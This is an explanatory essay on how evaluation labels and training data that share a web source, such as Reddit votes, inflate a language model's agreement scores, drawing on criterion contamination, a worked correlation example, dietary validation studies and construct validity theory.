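# What agreement with evaluation labels measures when the model was trained on the labels' source

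## How evaluation labels and training data come to share a source

Researchers usually test language models by comparing their answers with answers that people recorded beforehand. Many of those recorded answers come from the web, such as forum verdicts, votes on comments and published ratings, and language models are trained on text from the web too. A model can therefore match the recorded answers because it has the ability under test, because the answers were in its training data, or because it learned how one site's members write and vote, and researchers can't tell which from the score alone.

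A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring a model's answers against the labels, which are the answers on record for those items. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) describes two examples from GLUE, an older collection of language tests. In one, each item is a film review labeled "positive" or "negative", and the score is accuracy, the share of reviews where the model's answer matches the label. In the other, people rated the similarity of two sentences from 1 to 5, and the score is the correlation between the model's ratings and theirs. Both scores measure agreement, meaning any statistic of how closely a model's answers match the labels. Benchmark designers use agreement to infer a construct, which is something they want to learn about but can't observe directly, such as a grasp of tone or meaning.

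### What a model reads before the test

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of a model's training. The model predicts what comes next in a stretch of text, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the true continuation more probable. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reports that GPT-2 was trained this way on 40 gigabytes of internet text. Training collections have since grown much larger. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, lists 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), about three quarters of them from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

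This procedure treats exercises, answers, facts and opinions the same way. If a saved forum page contains a question, a reply and the reply's vote count, the model is trained to predict all three.

A training cutoff is the date after which no new text entered a model's training data, and different parts of the data can have different cutoffs. In the Olmo 3 collection, the web crawl ends in December 2024, the mathematical web pages in September 2024, and the Wikipedia text in March 2023. A Wikipedia article written in early 2024 is too late for the Wikipedia portion, but a copy on another site could have entered through the crawl.

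### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose a benchmark contains 100 accounts of quarrels, each with a label for whether the narrator was at fault, and 80 of the labels are "not at fault". A program that prints "not at fault" every time, without reading a word, scores 80%. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that takes away this kind of success:

κ = (A − E) / (1 − E)

A is the observed share of matches. E is the share expected if answers and labels kept their overall frequencies but were independent. "Not at fault" has frequency 1 in the constant program's answers and 0.8 in the labels, so E = 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.2 = 0.8. A is also 0.8, so kappa is 0. Suppose a model instead answers "at fault" 20 times and is right in 10 of them. It is then right in 70 of its other 80 answers, so its accuracy is also 80%. But its E is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so its kappa is 0.12 / 0.32, or about 0.38.

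Other corrections for chance are weaker. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), a study of how to choose training text, reports a "centered" accuracy that is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect model. If guessing means choosing between two answers by coin toss, the constant program still scores (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Having one answer much more common than the other also causes problems in practice. The Olmo 3 developers dropped BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, because models usually swung between predicting the more common answer and the rarer one.

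Kappa corrects only for the agreement expected from base rates, so a model that had memorised all 100 labels would still have a kappa of 1.

### Answer key or instrument check

People use agreement scores for two purposes, and a shared source undermines each in a different way. In the more familiar use, the researcher treats the labels as correct and uses the score to measure how well the model does a task, such as classifying film reviews.

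In the other use, the model is the measuring instrument. A researcher has it produce ratings for a million web pages, for example, or simulated answers to a survey. The labels serve as a criterion, an outside standard for checking the instrument. Good agreement on a few hundred labelled items is evidence that the model's output is also accurate on the unlabelled ones. Stoltz and colleagues draw a similar line between benchmarks, which help a researcher pick a model, and validation of the finished measure. In their view, the measure still needs validation even if the model did well on benchmarks.

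Developers often have a language model rate web pages for educational value on a scale from 0 to 5. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) gave one such model's rating instructions to human annotators, three for each of 100 pages, and the human scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's. The researchers had picked pages whose ratings were easy to shift by rewording, so the gap is probably not typical of the web at large.

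A model's score against an answer key correctly measures how often its answers match the key, whatever the model read in training, but it may not show that the model has the ability being tested. When a model is instead used as an instrument to rate items, its agreement with the labels may not hold for unlabelled items as a sign of accuracy. A model that makes the same mistakes as the labels will pass the check and then repeat those mistakes in its ratings.

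### Six routes from a source to both sides

A shared source is a site, community, dataset or model that supplied both the evaluation labels and some of the training data. If the 100 quarrels came from a forum whose readers vote on who was at fault, the forum's judgements could reach the model by at least six routes, listed here from most to least direct.

1. The training data contain the item with its label. A crawler saved the thread after the vote, verdict included. In a fill-in-the-blank test the plain text is enough, since the missing word is the label. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, found that GPT-2's training data included *The Jungle Book*, one of the books behind such a test, and they reported results on a different portion of it.
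2. The training data contain the item without its label, perhaps because the crawler came before the vote, or because the software that extracts text from web pages threw the result away.
3. The training data contain a semantic duplicate, a text with the same content or solution in other words. The narrator may have told the story on a second site.
4. The training data contain other items from the same community. None of the 100 quarrels is there, but thousands of others are, with verdicts and the arguments for them.
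5. The same annotators, or the same written guidelines, produced the labels and some of the training examples. A company might hire one team to write model answers for training and to mark the test. The two sets need have no text in common, only a convention about what a good answer looks like.
6. A quality filter selected the training text by the votes that also serve as labels. In this case the forum need not contribute a single page.

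Item contamination is the presence of a test item in the training data, with or without its label. Researchers commonly look for it by matching text. Li and colleagues, for instance, flagged pages that contained a benchmark question and at least one of its answer options. Text matching can miss a reworded item, and it cannot detect a shared community, shared guidelines or a filter.

Fresh test items have a similar limit. If every thread in the benchmark is newer than the training cutoff, the model cannot have been trained on those threads, but it may have been trained on years of earlier ones. It can acquire a learned style from them, meaning habits of writing and judging that belong to the source and are not part of the construct.

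### Votes as a filter on training text

Vote-based filtering is the least obvious of these routes, because the votes don't have to appear in the training text. Raw web crawls contain a lot of junk, so developers discard most of the text. To automate the choice, they need a definition of good text, and votes already provide one.

In an early case, GPT-2, Radford and colleagues collected pages linked from Reddit, keeping only links with at least 3 karma, Reddit's tally of votes for and against. They treated this as a rough sign that other users had found the link "interesting, educational, or just funny". The resulting collection, WebText, drew on 45 million links, none later than December 2017, and contained a little over 8 million documents after cleaning. The researchers removed all Wikipedia pages because many test sets draw on Wikipedia and the overlap could complicate the results. This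 addressed text shared between the training data and test sets. The votes were a looser connection, because users voted on posts that linked to pages, and WebText included those pages but not the Reddit discussions about them.

Five years later Li and colleagues used votes to choose some of their examples of good text. They trained a small text classifier to tell 200,000 good examples from 200,000 random web pages. Half of the good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of largely machine-written instructions and answers. The other half were questions from r/ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, each joined to its top-scoring answer. That answer needed a score of at least 5, and if two answers tied, the longer one was used. The classifier used single words and pairs of adjacent words to score every page in the pool by its resemblance to the good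 examples, and the researchers kept the top 10%. Models trained on those pages averaged 41.0 points on a core set of 22 tests, compared with 37.5 when the good examples were modeled on those used for GPT-3, GPT-2's successor.

This classifier is limited in what it can pass on because its training set contrasted top answers with random web pages, never with lower-ranked answers to the same question. It could learn how an exchange on r/ExplainLikeImFive differs from the rest of the web, but little about why one answer there ranks above another.

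Later pipelines reused the recipe. *Olmo 3* describes a classifier with the same two sources of good examples, plus two collections of chatbot conversations. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) also tried the pair, along with a version that took its good examples from the best-scoring part of the pipeline's own data. In October 2026, Ostendorff's *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* still described small classifiers of this type as the prevailing choice, and counted the one from 2024 among them. It also found that, across ten classifiers, between 43% and 62% of the variation in page scores was between sites rather than within them. This is a reason to think that filters act on communities as well as on pages, since a forum whose style scores well will tend to get many of its pages in.

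Some newer filters imitate scores assigned by a language model instead of relying on votes, but style still affects their decisions. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had a model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to preserve the information. Depending on the filter, between 5% and a little over 7% of the pages changed from rejected to accepted. For many models, outsiders cannot tell which kind of filter the developers used. Li and colleagues observed in 2024 that even developers who release a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, often describe its training data only in coarse terms.

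### The same votes as labels

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues published in 2023, uses Reddit votes directly as labels. Each of its 385,563 items has a post from one of 18 forums and two comments on it, with a label marking the comment that Reddit users preferred. Early comments collect votes simply because more people see them, so the researchers selected pairs in which the later comment had the higher score and labeled that comment as preferred. The labels are meant to measure helpfulness, but the researchers acknowledge that votes measure it imperfectly. The preferred comment is not necessarily more factual, and because scores are public, a high score attracts further votes.

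One of the 18 forums is r/ExplainLikeImFive, with 21,676 of the comparisons. A single comment there could have been used both as an example of good text for the 2024 filter and as the winner in a preference item. A model trained on the filtered pages has seen more prose in the style of that forum's popular answers, whether or not the pages included any of its threads. If the model's choices then agree with the votes, it may be better at judging explanations, or it may favour the forum's style. Li and colleagues measured how their filter changed scores on ordinary benchmarks, not agreement with Reddit votes, so the size of any effect on that agreement remains unknown. The connection is weaker still for GPT-2, because the WebText votes were for links posted anywhere on Reddit, not for competing comments under one question.

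In the Stanford dataset, the training and test labels also come from the same communities. Its creators split each forum's posts into training, validation and test sets, so that no post appears in two sets but every forum appears in all three. They expect a mid-sized model trained on all 18 forums to match 72–73% of the test labels, which is a kappa of roughly 0.45 because the two possible labels are about equally common. They also warn of poor results when a model is trained on one forum and tested on an unrelated one, such as cooking questions followed by car questions. The model's ignorance of cars would explain part of that drop, as would its unfamiliarity with car enthusiasts' taste.

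Ethayarajh and colleagues built a further model, SteamSHP, partly from these votes, and they recommend it for grading machine-written text. Reddit voters' preferences are therefore a large part of the standard it grades by. SteamSHP may agree with those voters because it can detect what is helpful, because it has learned what these forums reward, or both. The percentage of agreement alone does not show which.

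## Criterion contamination and the arithmetic of shared error

Employers faced a version of this problem long before language models existed. A company that tests applicants wants to know whether high scorers become good workers, so it compares the test scores of the people it hires with a later record of their work, often a supervisor's rating. That rating is the criterion. If it reflects something besides good work, and the test reflects the same thing, the two will agree for a reason unrelated to good work.

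Personnel psychologists, who study hiring and job performance, have classified the ways a criterion can go wrong. Their terms also apply to labels from the web if we treat a benchmark item as the worker, the model's answer as the test score, and the label as the supervisor's rating.

### What a criterion leaves out and lets in

In 1949 the psychologist Robert Thorndike used the term "ultimate criterion" for what a hiring or training programme is finally meant to achieve. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) points out that this is an abstraction, and that any measure researchers can obtain only approximates it. The measure they obtain is called the actual criterion. American psychologists who tested aircrew in the Second World War, for example, wanted to predict performance in combat, but they seldom had usable records of it, so they checked most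 of their tests against training results. If grades in gunnery school depend partly on verbal skill, though, a vocabulary test may predict the grades well but be no help in choosing combat gunners.

Brown's textbook chapter *Evaluating Criterion* explains the main terms using an administrative assistant's job. Suppose the ultimate criterion includes typing, punctuality, filing and written communication. Of these, the boss's rating covers only typing and punctuality, and it also goes up if the boss finds the assistant attractive. The rating has some relevance, which Brown defines as the share of the variance in the ultimate criterion that the actual criterion accounts for. It is deficient because it omits filing and written communication, and contaminated because attractiveness is not part of the job.

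Shortly after the war Brogden and Taylor (1950), in *The theory and classification of criterion bias*, complained that psychologists had given "little attention and less effort" to how criteria are constructed. A teaching guide from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, SIOP's *Criterion Theory and Development* (2018), lists four faults adapted from their paper, and a forum's votes could have all of them:

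- Deficiency: the votes may take no account of whether an explanation is true.
- Contamination: a comment can collect votes because it was posted early.
- Unequal scale units: the step from 2 votes to 12 may mark a larger difference in quality than the step from 1,002 to 1,012.
- Distortion: a researcher who combines votes with other marks of quality may give them the wrong weights.

How much contamination matters depends on whether it correlates with the predictors, a distinction that Gottfredson (1991) takes from Brogden and Taylor in *The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of Job Performance*. If supervisors favour tall workers, a test that also favours tall people will look better than it should, but if none of the tests is related to height, the favouritism will not affect which one looks best. The National Research Council likewise considers contamination most serious when the irrelevant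 factor correlates with the predictor. It describes the worst case, in a phrase from the psychologist Lee Cronbach, as one that raises "the apparent validity of one predictor while lowering the apparent validity of another".

Even a well-designed criterion can favour one test over another because of the tasks it includes. The National Research Council reports how Marine Corps riflemen's scores on a hands-on test correlated with their general technical aptitude scores. The correlation was 0.51 for land navigation and 0.13 for live rifle fire. The navigation scores were also more reliable, but the correlations still differ, at about 0.60 and 0.19, after each is divided by the square root of the task's reliability. An evaluator who gave navigation more weight in the total score would therefore make the aptitude test look better without any change in the test or the riflemen.

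### The supervisor who has seen the scores

In the classic case of criterion contamination, the person who supplies the criterion knows the test scores. SIOP describes a supervisor who learns that an employee had a top score on a critical reasoning test and then rates that employee's decisions. The score may influence the rating as much as the decisions do, or more. Scores will then correlate with ratings even if the test measures nothing useful, because the scores helped produce the ratings. The obvious precaution is to keep the scores from anyone who will rate the employees.

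Supervisors also form expectations without seeing a score. Lefkowitz and Battista (1995), in *Potential Sources of Criterion Bias in Supervisor Ratings Used for Test Validation*, looked for this and other contaminants in ratings from a study to validate a hiring test. Supervisors' expectations of employees' qualifications correlated with the ratings they gave after one month but not after five. Ethnicity had no association with the one-month ratings, but by five months supervisors were rating members of their own ethnic group significantly higher. How much a supervisor liked an employee was very strongly associated with the rating, separate from the employee's ability.

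Of these, the expectations are most like a leaked score, and supervisors may have relied on them less once they had seen more of the work. Liking is a larger contaminant, but it makes a test look valid only if likeable people also tend to score higher on it.

Supervisor ratings remain a popular criterion for judging hiring tests. The commentary *E pluribus unum* suggests that these ratings may carry "an aura of an independent and external third-party outcome", and recommends also considering other criteria, such as job knowledge and work samples. Forum votes have a similar appeal because they come from many strangers, almost none of whom have a stake in the model.

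### A leak in the other direction

With a language model, information usually leaks in the other direction, from the labels' source to the model. Reddit users cast the votes behind the Stanford preference labels without consulting a model's answers, but the forums' posts and opinions could enter the training data of later models. A closer workplace parallel would be an applicant who had read years of the supervisor's appraisals before taking the test and had learned what kind of answer the supervisor praises.

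Whether "criterion contamination" still applies depends on which parts of the classic case one considers essential. The term assumes that the ultimate criterion differs from the actual one. This is true of forum labels if the researcher wants to measure something beyond the votes, such as helpfulness. If the researcher only wants to predict how the forum will vote, the vote is the ultimate criterion and the task is to learn the forum's habits.

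The criterion must also contain systematic variation from outside the construct. Votes do, because early comments and funny ones collect extra votes. Under the National Research Council's definition, a criterion measure is contaminated if factors outside the construct affect it, whatever their origin, so the labels were contaminated before the model existed.

In the supervisor's case, though, the contamination came from the test that the researcher was checking. This part does not carry over, because the model had no influence on the labels. Training changed the model, giving it habits that match the irrelevant part of the labels. (There are exceptions: if annotators ask a chatbot for help, the leak runs in the classic direction.)

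A correlation between the predictor and the irrelevant part of the criterion inflates the estimate of validity. This correlation is present both when the test influenced the rating and when the raters' habits influenced the model. The arithmetic is the same in both cases because a correlation doesn't depend on which variable influenced the other, so "criterion contamination" is a reasonable term for both.

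The direction of the leak does affect the remedy. A company can hide test scores from a supervisor who has yet to write the ratings, but hiding a model's answers from people who voted years ago would not help. The researcher must either keep the source out of the training data, which is rarely possible with another organisation's model, or find labels from somewhere else. Gottfredson treats leaks to the person being tested as a problem of test security, in which examinees may know the items in advance. She suggests, among other things, revising the test often and using alternative forms. These measures would help against item contamination in a benchmark, but not against an applicant or a model that has learned the examiner's taste.

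### Noise, shared methods and incorporation

Brown counts both random measurement error and systematic bias as contamination. It is better to keep them apart, because random error makes every model look worse, while systematic bias can favour one of them. Suppose one model's answers correlate 0.2 with a careful label and another's correlate 0.8. Random annotator errors that halve the first correlation to 0.1 also halve the second to 0.4, so the better model stays ahead. Gottfredson makes the same point about hiring, that given a large enough sample, a less reliable criterion leads to the same choice of tests as a more reliable one, as long as both measure the same kind of performance.

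Common-method variance, the variation two measures share because researchers collected them in the same way, is closer to the shared-source problem. If one survey asks employees to agree or disagree with statements about their managers and about their health, people who tend to agree with everything can create a correlation between the answers on the two topics. As with a shared source, a common cause influenced both measures, and neither influenced the other. Some definitions include a common source as well as a common method.

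Common-method variance is shared variation that arises while people are answering, so changing the format, for instance from ratings to a choice between pairs, can reduce it. But a model that acquired a forum's taste earlier, in training, can apply that taste in either format.

In medical testing, incorporation bias arises when the test under evaluation is part of the standard used to evaluate it. Suppose doctors record an infection whenever either a blood test or a scan is positive, and researchers then use those records to judge the blood test. Every positive blood test will count as correct, even if the test picks its positives at random. A benchmark would have the same fault if its labels came from a majority vote that included the model under test. Labels from a forum that was merely in the model's training data do not have this fault, because the model's answers were not among the votes.

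### Two models and one contaminated label

To see how far contamination can mislead, suppose researchers want to measure how helpful each forum comment is. Call that construct T, and let S be the strength of a feature that the forum's members reward for its own sake, such as a joking tone. Assume for now that T and S are independent, so joking comments are no more or less helpful than others. All the variables are standardised, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

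The label L depends equally on the two:

L = 0.6T + 0.6S + error

The numbers in front of T and S are called loadings. Squaring them shows that 0.36 of the label's variance comes from helpfulness and 0.36 from the forum's habits. The remaining 0.28 comes from random error.

Two models rate the same comments. Model A has mostly learned the forum's habits, with a loading of 0.2 on T and 0.9 on S. Model B judges helpfulness well and is little affected by tone, with a loading of 0.8 on T and 0.1 on S. Each model's ratings also contain random error that is independent of everything else. Because T has a variance of 1, a model's loading on T is also its correlation with T. The true validities are therefore 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B.

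The correlation between a model and the label is the sum of two products, one for each thing they have in common. For model A this gives

0.2 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.12 + 0.54 = 0.66

and for model B

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.48 + 0.06 = 0.54.

Model A wins, and more than four fifths of its agreement comes from S.

Now suppose the researchers obtain an independent label, one that measures the same construct but whose errors share no cause with the model's errors. They might give the comments' advice to people with the problem in question and record whether it worked. Let this label be L′ = 0.6T + error. The S terms drop out, and the ranking reverses.

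| | Loading on T | Loading on S | Agreement with L | Agreement with L′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| Model B | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

The two labels have the same relevance in Brown's sense, because each shares 36% of its variance with helpfulness. The other 64% of the variance in L′ is noise that no model can match, but more than half of the other 64% in L comes from a habit that a model can learn.

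A model that tracked helpfulness perfectly, with a loading of 1 on T and 0 on S, would have an agreement of 0.60 with L, which is lower than Model A's. A model that tracked the forum's habits perfectly and helpfulness not at all would also score 0.60, so this benchmark could not distinguish the two. To score above 0.60, a developer would have to build a model that tracked both helpfulness and the forum's habits.

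Both models score lower against L′. Only 36% of the variance in L′ comes from helpfulness, so a perfect judge would also reach only 0.60 against it, and B's score of 0.48 doesn't show that B is mediocre.

### More items and more voters

Collecting more data reduces the chance variation in a score but doesn't remove the error a model shares with the labels. Chance would typically move A's measured agreement by about 0.06 in either direction with 100 comments, and by about 0.006 with 10,000. The measurements would still converge on 0.66, the true correlation between A and L. A researcher who might reasonably be unsure which model was better after 100 comments would be almost certain after 10,000 that it was A.

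More voters don't help either. Suppose L is one member's rating, and that other members share the forum's habits but make random errors of their own. Averaging the ratings of k members cancels some of the random error and leaves both T and S in place. The agreement with the average is the agreement with one member divided by

√(0.72 + 0.28/k).

With ten members, A's agreement rises to 0.76 and B's to 0.62. Its lead grows from 0.12 to 0.14.

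Researchers sometimes get a similar effect by calculation. A label's reliability is the share of its variance that would reappear if the measurement were repeated, and a common way to estimate it is to correlate the ratings of two annotators. For two members of this forum the correlation is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.72. The usual correction for an unreliable label divides the agreement by the square root of the reliability:

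- Model A: 0.66 / √0.72 = 0.78
- Model B: 0.54 / √0.72 = 0.64

These are the agreements the models would have with the average of infinitely many members. The correction treats everything members have in common as the construct, so it counts their shared taste for jokes as helpfulness. It moves A's figure further from its true validity of 0.2 and B's closer to 0.8, but B still comes second.

High agreement among annotators who all come from one community is weak evidence against contamination, because a stronger shared habit would also make them agree more.

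A fresh vote from the same forum can still help detect memorisation. The example assumes that the model's random error is unrelated to the label's, which is false if the model has memorised the labels. A model that reproduced L, random error included, would have an agreement of 1 with it. If other members then rated the same comments, that model's agreement with the new ratings would fall to 0.72. Model A's would stay at 0.66, because A learned what members have in common and not the random error in L, so the fresh vote would not detect the style it learned.

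### A second label, and a third

The agreement with L′ puts the models in the right order, but 0.12 and 0.48 are well below the true validities of 0.2 and 0.8. To correct them, the researcher needs to know how good L′ itself is. A second label can supply this. If a model and two labels have nothing in common except T, the model's correlation with each label is its own validity times that label's validity, and the correlation between the labels is the product of their two validities. Multiplying the first two correlations and dividing by the third removes the labels' validities and leaves the square of the model's:

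validity = √(agreement with label 1 × agreement with label 2 / correlation between the labels)

The forum label L is already available, but using it as one of the two labels leaves the estimate for model A inflated, because part of the agreement between A and L still comes from jokes, which affect both. The correlation between L and L′ is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so the formula gives √(0.66 × 0.12 / 0.36) = 0.47 for A, more than twice the true value. For B it gives √(0.54 × 0.48 / 0.36) = 0.85, which is only slightly too high. One independent label is therefore enough to put B ahead again.

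With two labels of the L′ type, each with its own separate errors, the formula gives the right answers:

- Model A: √(0.12 × 0.12 / 0.36) = 0.2
- Model B: √(0.48 × 0.48 / 0.36) = 0.8

The errors in the two new labels have to be independent of each other as well as of the model. Suppose both labels come from the same panel of teachers, who prefer long answers, and neither model shares this preference. If the preference has a loading of 0.6 in each label, the correlation between the labels rises to 0.72 while the models' agreement with them stays the same. The formula then gives 0.14 for A and 0.57 for B. Both figures are too low because the teachers' shared preference inflates the formula's estimate of the labels' accuracy.

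The formula also doesn't show what T is. It recovers the model's correlation with whatever the two labels have in common, which may be narrower than the researcher intended. Brown reports a 1995 analysis by Bommer and colleagues in which objective and subjective measures of job performance had a corrected correlation of only 0.389. Production records and supervisors' ratings evidently capture somewhat different things. If researchers used these two as their labels, the estimate would omit anything that only one of them captures, such as cooperation with colleagues, so the combined criterion would be deficient even if the labels were independent. The multitrait-multimethod matrix, a table of correlations among several constructs, each measured in several ways, offers a fuller check.

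### When style and quality go together

In practice, a forum's habits are usually related to quality. Members may like clear paragraphs partly because clarity helps readers. Suppose the correlation between T and S is 0.3, all the loadings are unchanged, and the random errors are smaller so that the variances remain 1.

Model A's agreement with L rises from 0.66 to 0.86, and B's from 0.54 to 0.70. But A's true validity also rises, from 0.2 to 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.47, because sensitivity to the forum's style now helps a model predict helpfulness. B's validity barely changes, from 0.8 to 0.83. Agreement with an independent label is 0.28 for A and 0.50 for B, so B still leads, but by less than before.

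Some of A's agreement through style is now legitimate, in the sense that style predicts helpfulness on these comments. A researcher who removed all the variation connected with S would also remove some of the helpfulness. An estimate from two independent labels would put A's validity at 0.47, which would be correct for comments like these but would not show how A produced its ratings. On comments where style and helpfulness are unrelated, perhaps because the writers had all copied the forum's manner, A's validity would fall back to 0.2.

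The correlation can also be negative. If members tend to reward the less helpful comments, with a correlation of −0.3, A's true validity is −0.07, so it would pick out helpful comments slightly less well than random guessing. Its agreement with L would be 0.46, still higher than model B's 0.38.

### Food questionnaires and the OPEN study

Nutrition researchers have measured the effect of shared error on a real validation study. Many large studies of diet and disease use a food frequency questionnaire, which asks people how often they usually eat each item on a fixed list. Researchers have often checked the questionnaire against 24-hour recalls, in which people report everything they ate the previous day. Both methods rely on people's own accounts, so someone embarrassed about snacks may leave them out of both. *Measurement error adjustment in essential fatty acid intake from a food frequency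 questionnaire* explains that when the same factors affect both methods, the correlation between the methods is too high.

The OPEN study added a standard that does not depend on what people report. According to *Observing Protein & Energy Nutrition (OPEN) Study*, a page from the US National Cancer Institute's Epidemiology and Genomics Research Program, 484 men and women in Maryland, aged 40 to 69, took part in 1999 and 2000. They filled in a questionnaire, gave two recalls on separate days, and provided biological measurements.

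For energy, the researchers used doubly labelled water, which contains heavy forms of hydrogen and oxygen. The body loses the hydrogen as water, and the oxygen as both water and carbon dioxide. The difference between the two rates of loss shows how much carbon dioxide a person produces, and therefore how much energy they use. If their weight is stable, this is close to the energy they eat over time. For protein, the researchers measured nitrogen in urine, where most of the nitrogen from dietary protein ends up. These measurements also have errors, but the errors aren't caused by people wanting to appear moderate.

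In the example's terms, the questionnaire corresponds to the model, the recall to L, and the biological measurement to L′. The questionnaire and the recall share errors because the same person answered both, whereas a model shares a forum's errors because it was trained on the forum.

Kipnis and colleagues (2003), in *Structure of dietary measurement error*, used the biological measurements to estimate how much the questionnaire would weaken an association between diet and disease. If a high intake of protein or energy truly doubled the risk of a disease, a study that relied on the questionnaire would show an increase of at most 10% (a relative risk of 1.1). On the logarithmic scale such studies normally use, at most about 14% of the association remains.

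The questionnaire did better when the researchers adjusted protein for total energy, for example by expressing it as a share of all calories. A person who forgets whole meals understates both protein and energy, so part of the error cancels out. With this adjustment, a true doubling of risk would appear as a relative risk of about 1.3. But the recalls were also most misleading for adjusted protein. Researchers who used them as the standard would have underestimated the weakening of the risk estimate by up to 60% and thought the questionnaire considerably more accurate than it was.

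Later studies with biological measurements are consistent with this. The Epidemiology and Genomics Research Program's *Evaluating the Measurement Error Structure of Self-Report Dietary Assessment Instruments* found that people underreported energy by 6% to 26% on recalls and 24% to 33% on questionnaires. Underreporting creates a false correlation only when the people who leave out the most on one form also leave out the most on the other. If everyone left out exactly a fifth of what they ate, the correlations would stay the same.

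Recalls were still the better method for most purposes because they had less systematic error than the questionnaires. They had more random error, since what people eat varies from day to day, but averaging several recalls reduces it. The biological measurements also vary over time, and an analysis that ignores this will exaggerate how much error the two self-reports share. Researchers can correct for this by repeating the biological measurement on some participants.

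This kind of check is available for very few parts of the diet. The Epidemiology and Genomics Research Program lists suitable biological markers for energy, protein, potassium and sodium, and states that nobody knows how far the results apply to other nutrients.

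## The intended construct and the style a model has learned

Nutrition researchers could check a food questionnaire against the nitrogen in people's urine. Nobody has a comparable measurement of who was at fault in a quarrel, or of how well a model judges quarrels. Psychologists have the same difficulty with traits such as anxiety. In the 1950s, under the name "construct validity", they began to work out what evidence could show that a test measures something when there is no trustworthy criterion to check it against.

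### What accounts for the scores

The founding paper, *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), defines a construct as an attribute that psychologists suppose people have and assume affects test performance. It describes the researcher's problem as "What constructs account for variance in test performance?"

In their example, test scores have a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. A researcher who only wants to predict sweating needs the correlation and a description of the conditions. But a researcher who claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety is interpreting the correlation, and there may be other interpretations. Perhaps students with high scores are academically ambitious and take a failed exam harder. If so, a threat to their money should give different results. Ambition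 also becomes an unlikely explanation if the scores correlate with friends' ratings of tenseness but hardly at all with career aims or social class.

A model may agree with a forum's verdicts because it has learned the forum's taste rather than because it has good moral judgement.

Rival explanations of this kind have turned out to be correct before. Cronbach and Meehl mention a test of reasoning from data in which scores depended strongly on a tendency to answer "probably true" rather than "certainly true", whatever the question. They also describe tests of empathy in which a judge observes someone briefly and then predicts that person's answers to a questionnaire. A mathematical analysis showed that the scores depended on assumptions the judge made about everyone. A judge who knew roughly how people usually answer could therefore do well without noticing anything about the particular person,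 much as a model could do well by knowing how a forum usually votes.

The criterion may also be no better than the test. Suppose a psychologist checks a drawing test for "compulsive rigidity" against a psychiatrist's ratings, and the psychiatrist rated one easy-going patient as rigid partly because he straightened a desk blotter. Cronbach and Meehl see no reason to treat the blotter as better evidence than the drawing. A test can even become better than its criterion. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly matched what felt hot, but thermometers proved more consistent than touch and are now the standard. Where a model disagrees with a forum, the model's judgments could likewise be better, but showing this would require evidence from outside the forum.

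### Irrelevant clues, hidden assumptions and causes

In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), the psychologist Samuel Messick described two ways a test can fail to match its construct. Construct underrepresentation means that the test omits part of the construct, and construct-irrelevant variance means that something else affects the scores. These correspond to deficiency and contamination in a criterion, and Messick expected to find some of each in every assessment.

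Construct-irrelevant variance can make a test too hard or too easy. A history exam with difficult prose is too hard for weak readers who know the history. A sight-reading exercise is too easy for a musician who has already practised the piece, and a test question is too easy if its format gives a clue to the answer. The practised piece resembles item contamination, while learned style is more like the clue, because a model can use it on posts it has never seen.

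In *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, educational researcher Michael Kane (1990) proposed writing out the reasoning that leads from a score to a conclusion as an argument, including its assumptions, and then collecting evidence on the assumptions that look most doubtful. He compared researchers without such a guide to a pilot who is flying fast but can't tell where he is going because he has lost his radio and compass.

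In all three approaches, researchers establish validity for an interpretation of the scores. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, returned to the simpler idea that validity is a property of the test itself. They defined a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test results. They concluded that validation research should study the processes by which the attribute affects the results, rather than how the attribute relates to other attributes.

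### Four verdicts on one model

Suppose a model agrees well with a forum's verdicts but responds only to the narrator's tone, not to the facts of the quarrel. It answers "at fault" when the narrator sounds scornful and "not at fault" when the narrator sounds sorry.

Tone distorts both the model's answers, which are supposed to measure who was at fault in each post, and its agreement score, which is supposed to measure how well the model judges.

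Cronbach and Meehl would wait for more evidence. A model with good judgement should also do well on quarrels described in other ways, such as in a neutral third-person summary, and this model would fail. But if the researcher checked it only on writing in which scornful people are usually at fault, it would pass every check, and none would count against the interpretation that it has good judgement. Cronbach and Meehl accept this risk, writing that a construct is "at best adopted, never demonstrated to be 'correct'".

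Messick treats validity as a matter of degree and would count the model's use of tone as construct-irrelevant variance. He would also consider the consequences of using the model. If a company used it to settle disputes between customers, people who write bluntly, perhaps in a second language, would lose more often than they should. For Messick, harm matters to validity when it comes from a fault in the measurement, as it does here.

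Kane would ask what the researcher was claiming. The agreement score supports a claim about the forum's verdicts on similar posts, but gives little support for a claim about judgement.

The definition of validity by Borsboom and colleagues requires the attribute being measured to be a cause of the results, but not the only cause or the main one. Under this definition, the model's answers are not a valid measure of fault, however high the agreement, because changing the facts would not change the answers. This would be true even if scornful narrators had been at fault in every post on record. A model that responded mostly to tone and slightly to the facts would meet the definition. Model A in the earlier example, with its loading of 0.2 on helpfulness, would also meet it if helpfulness affected its ratings.

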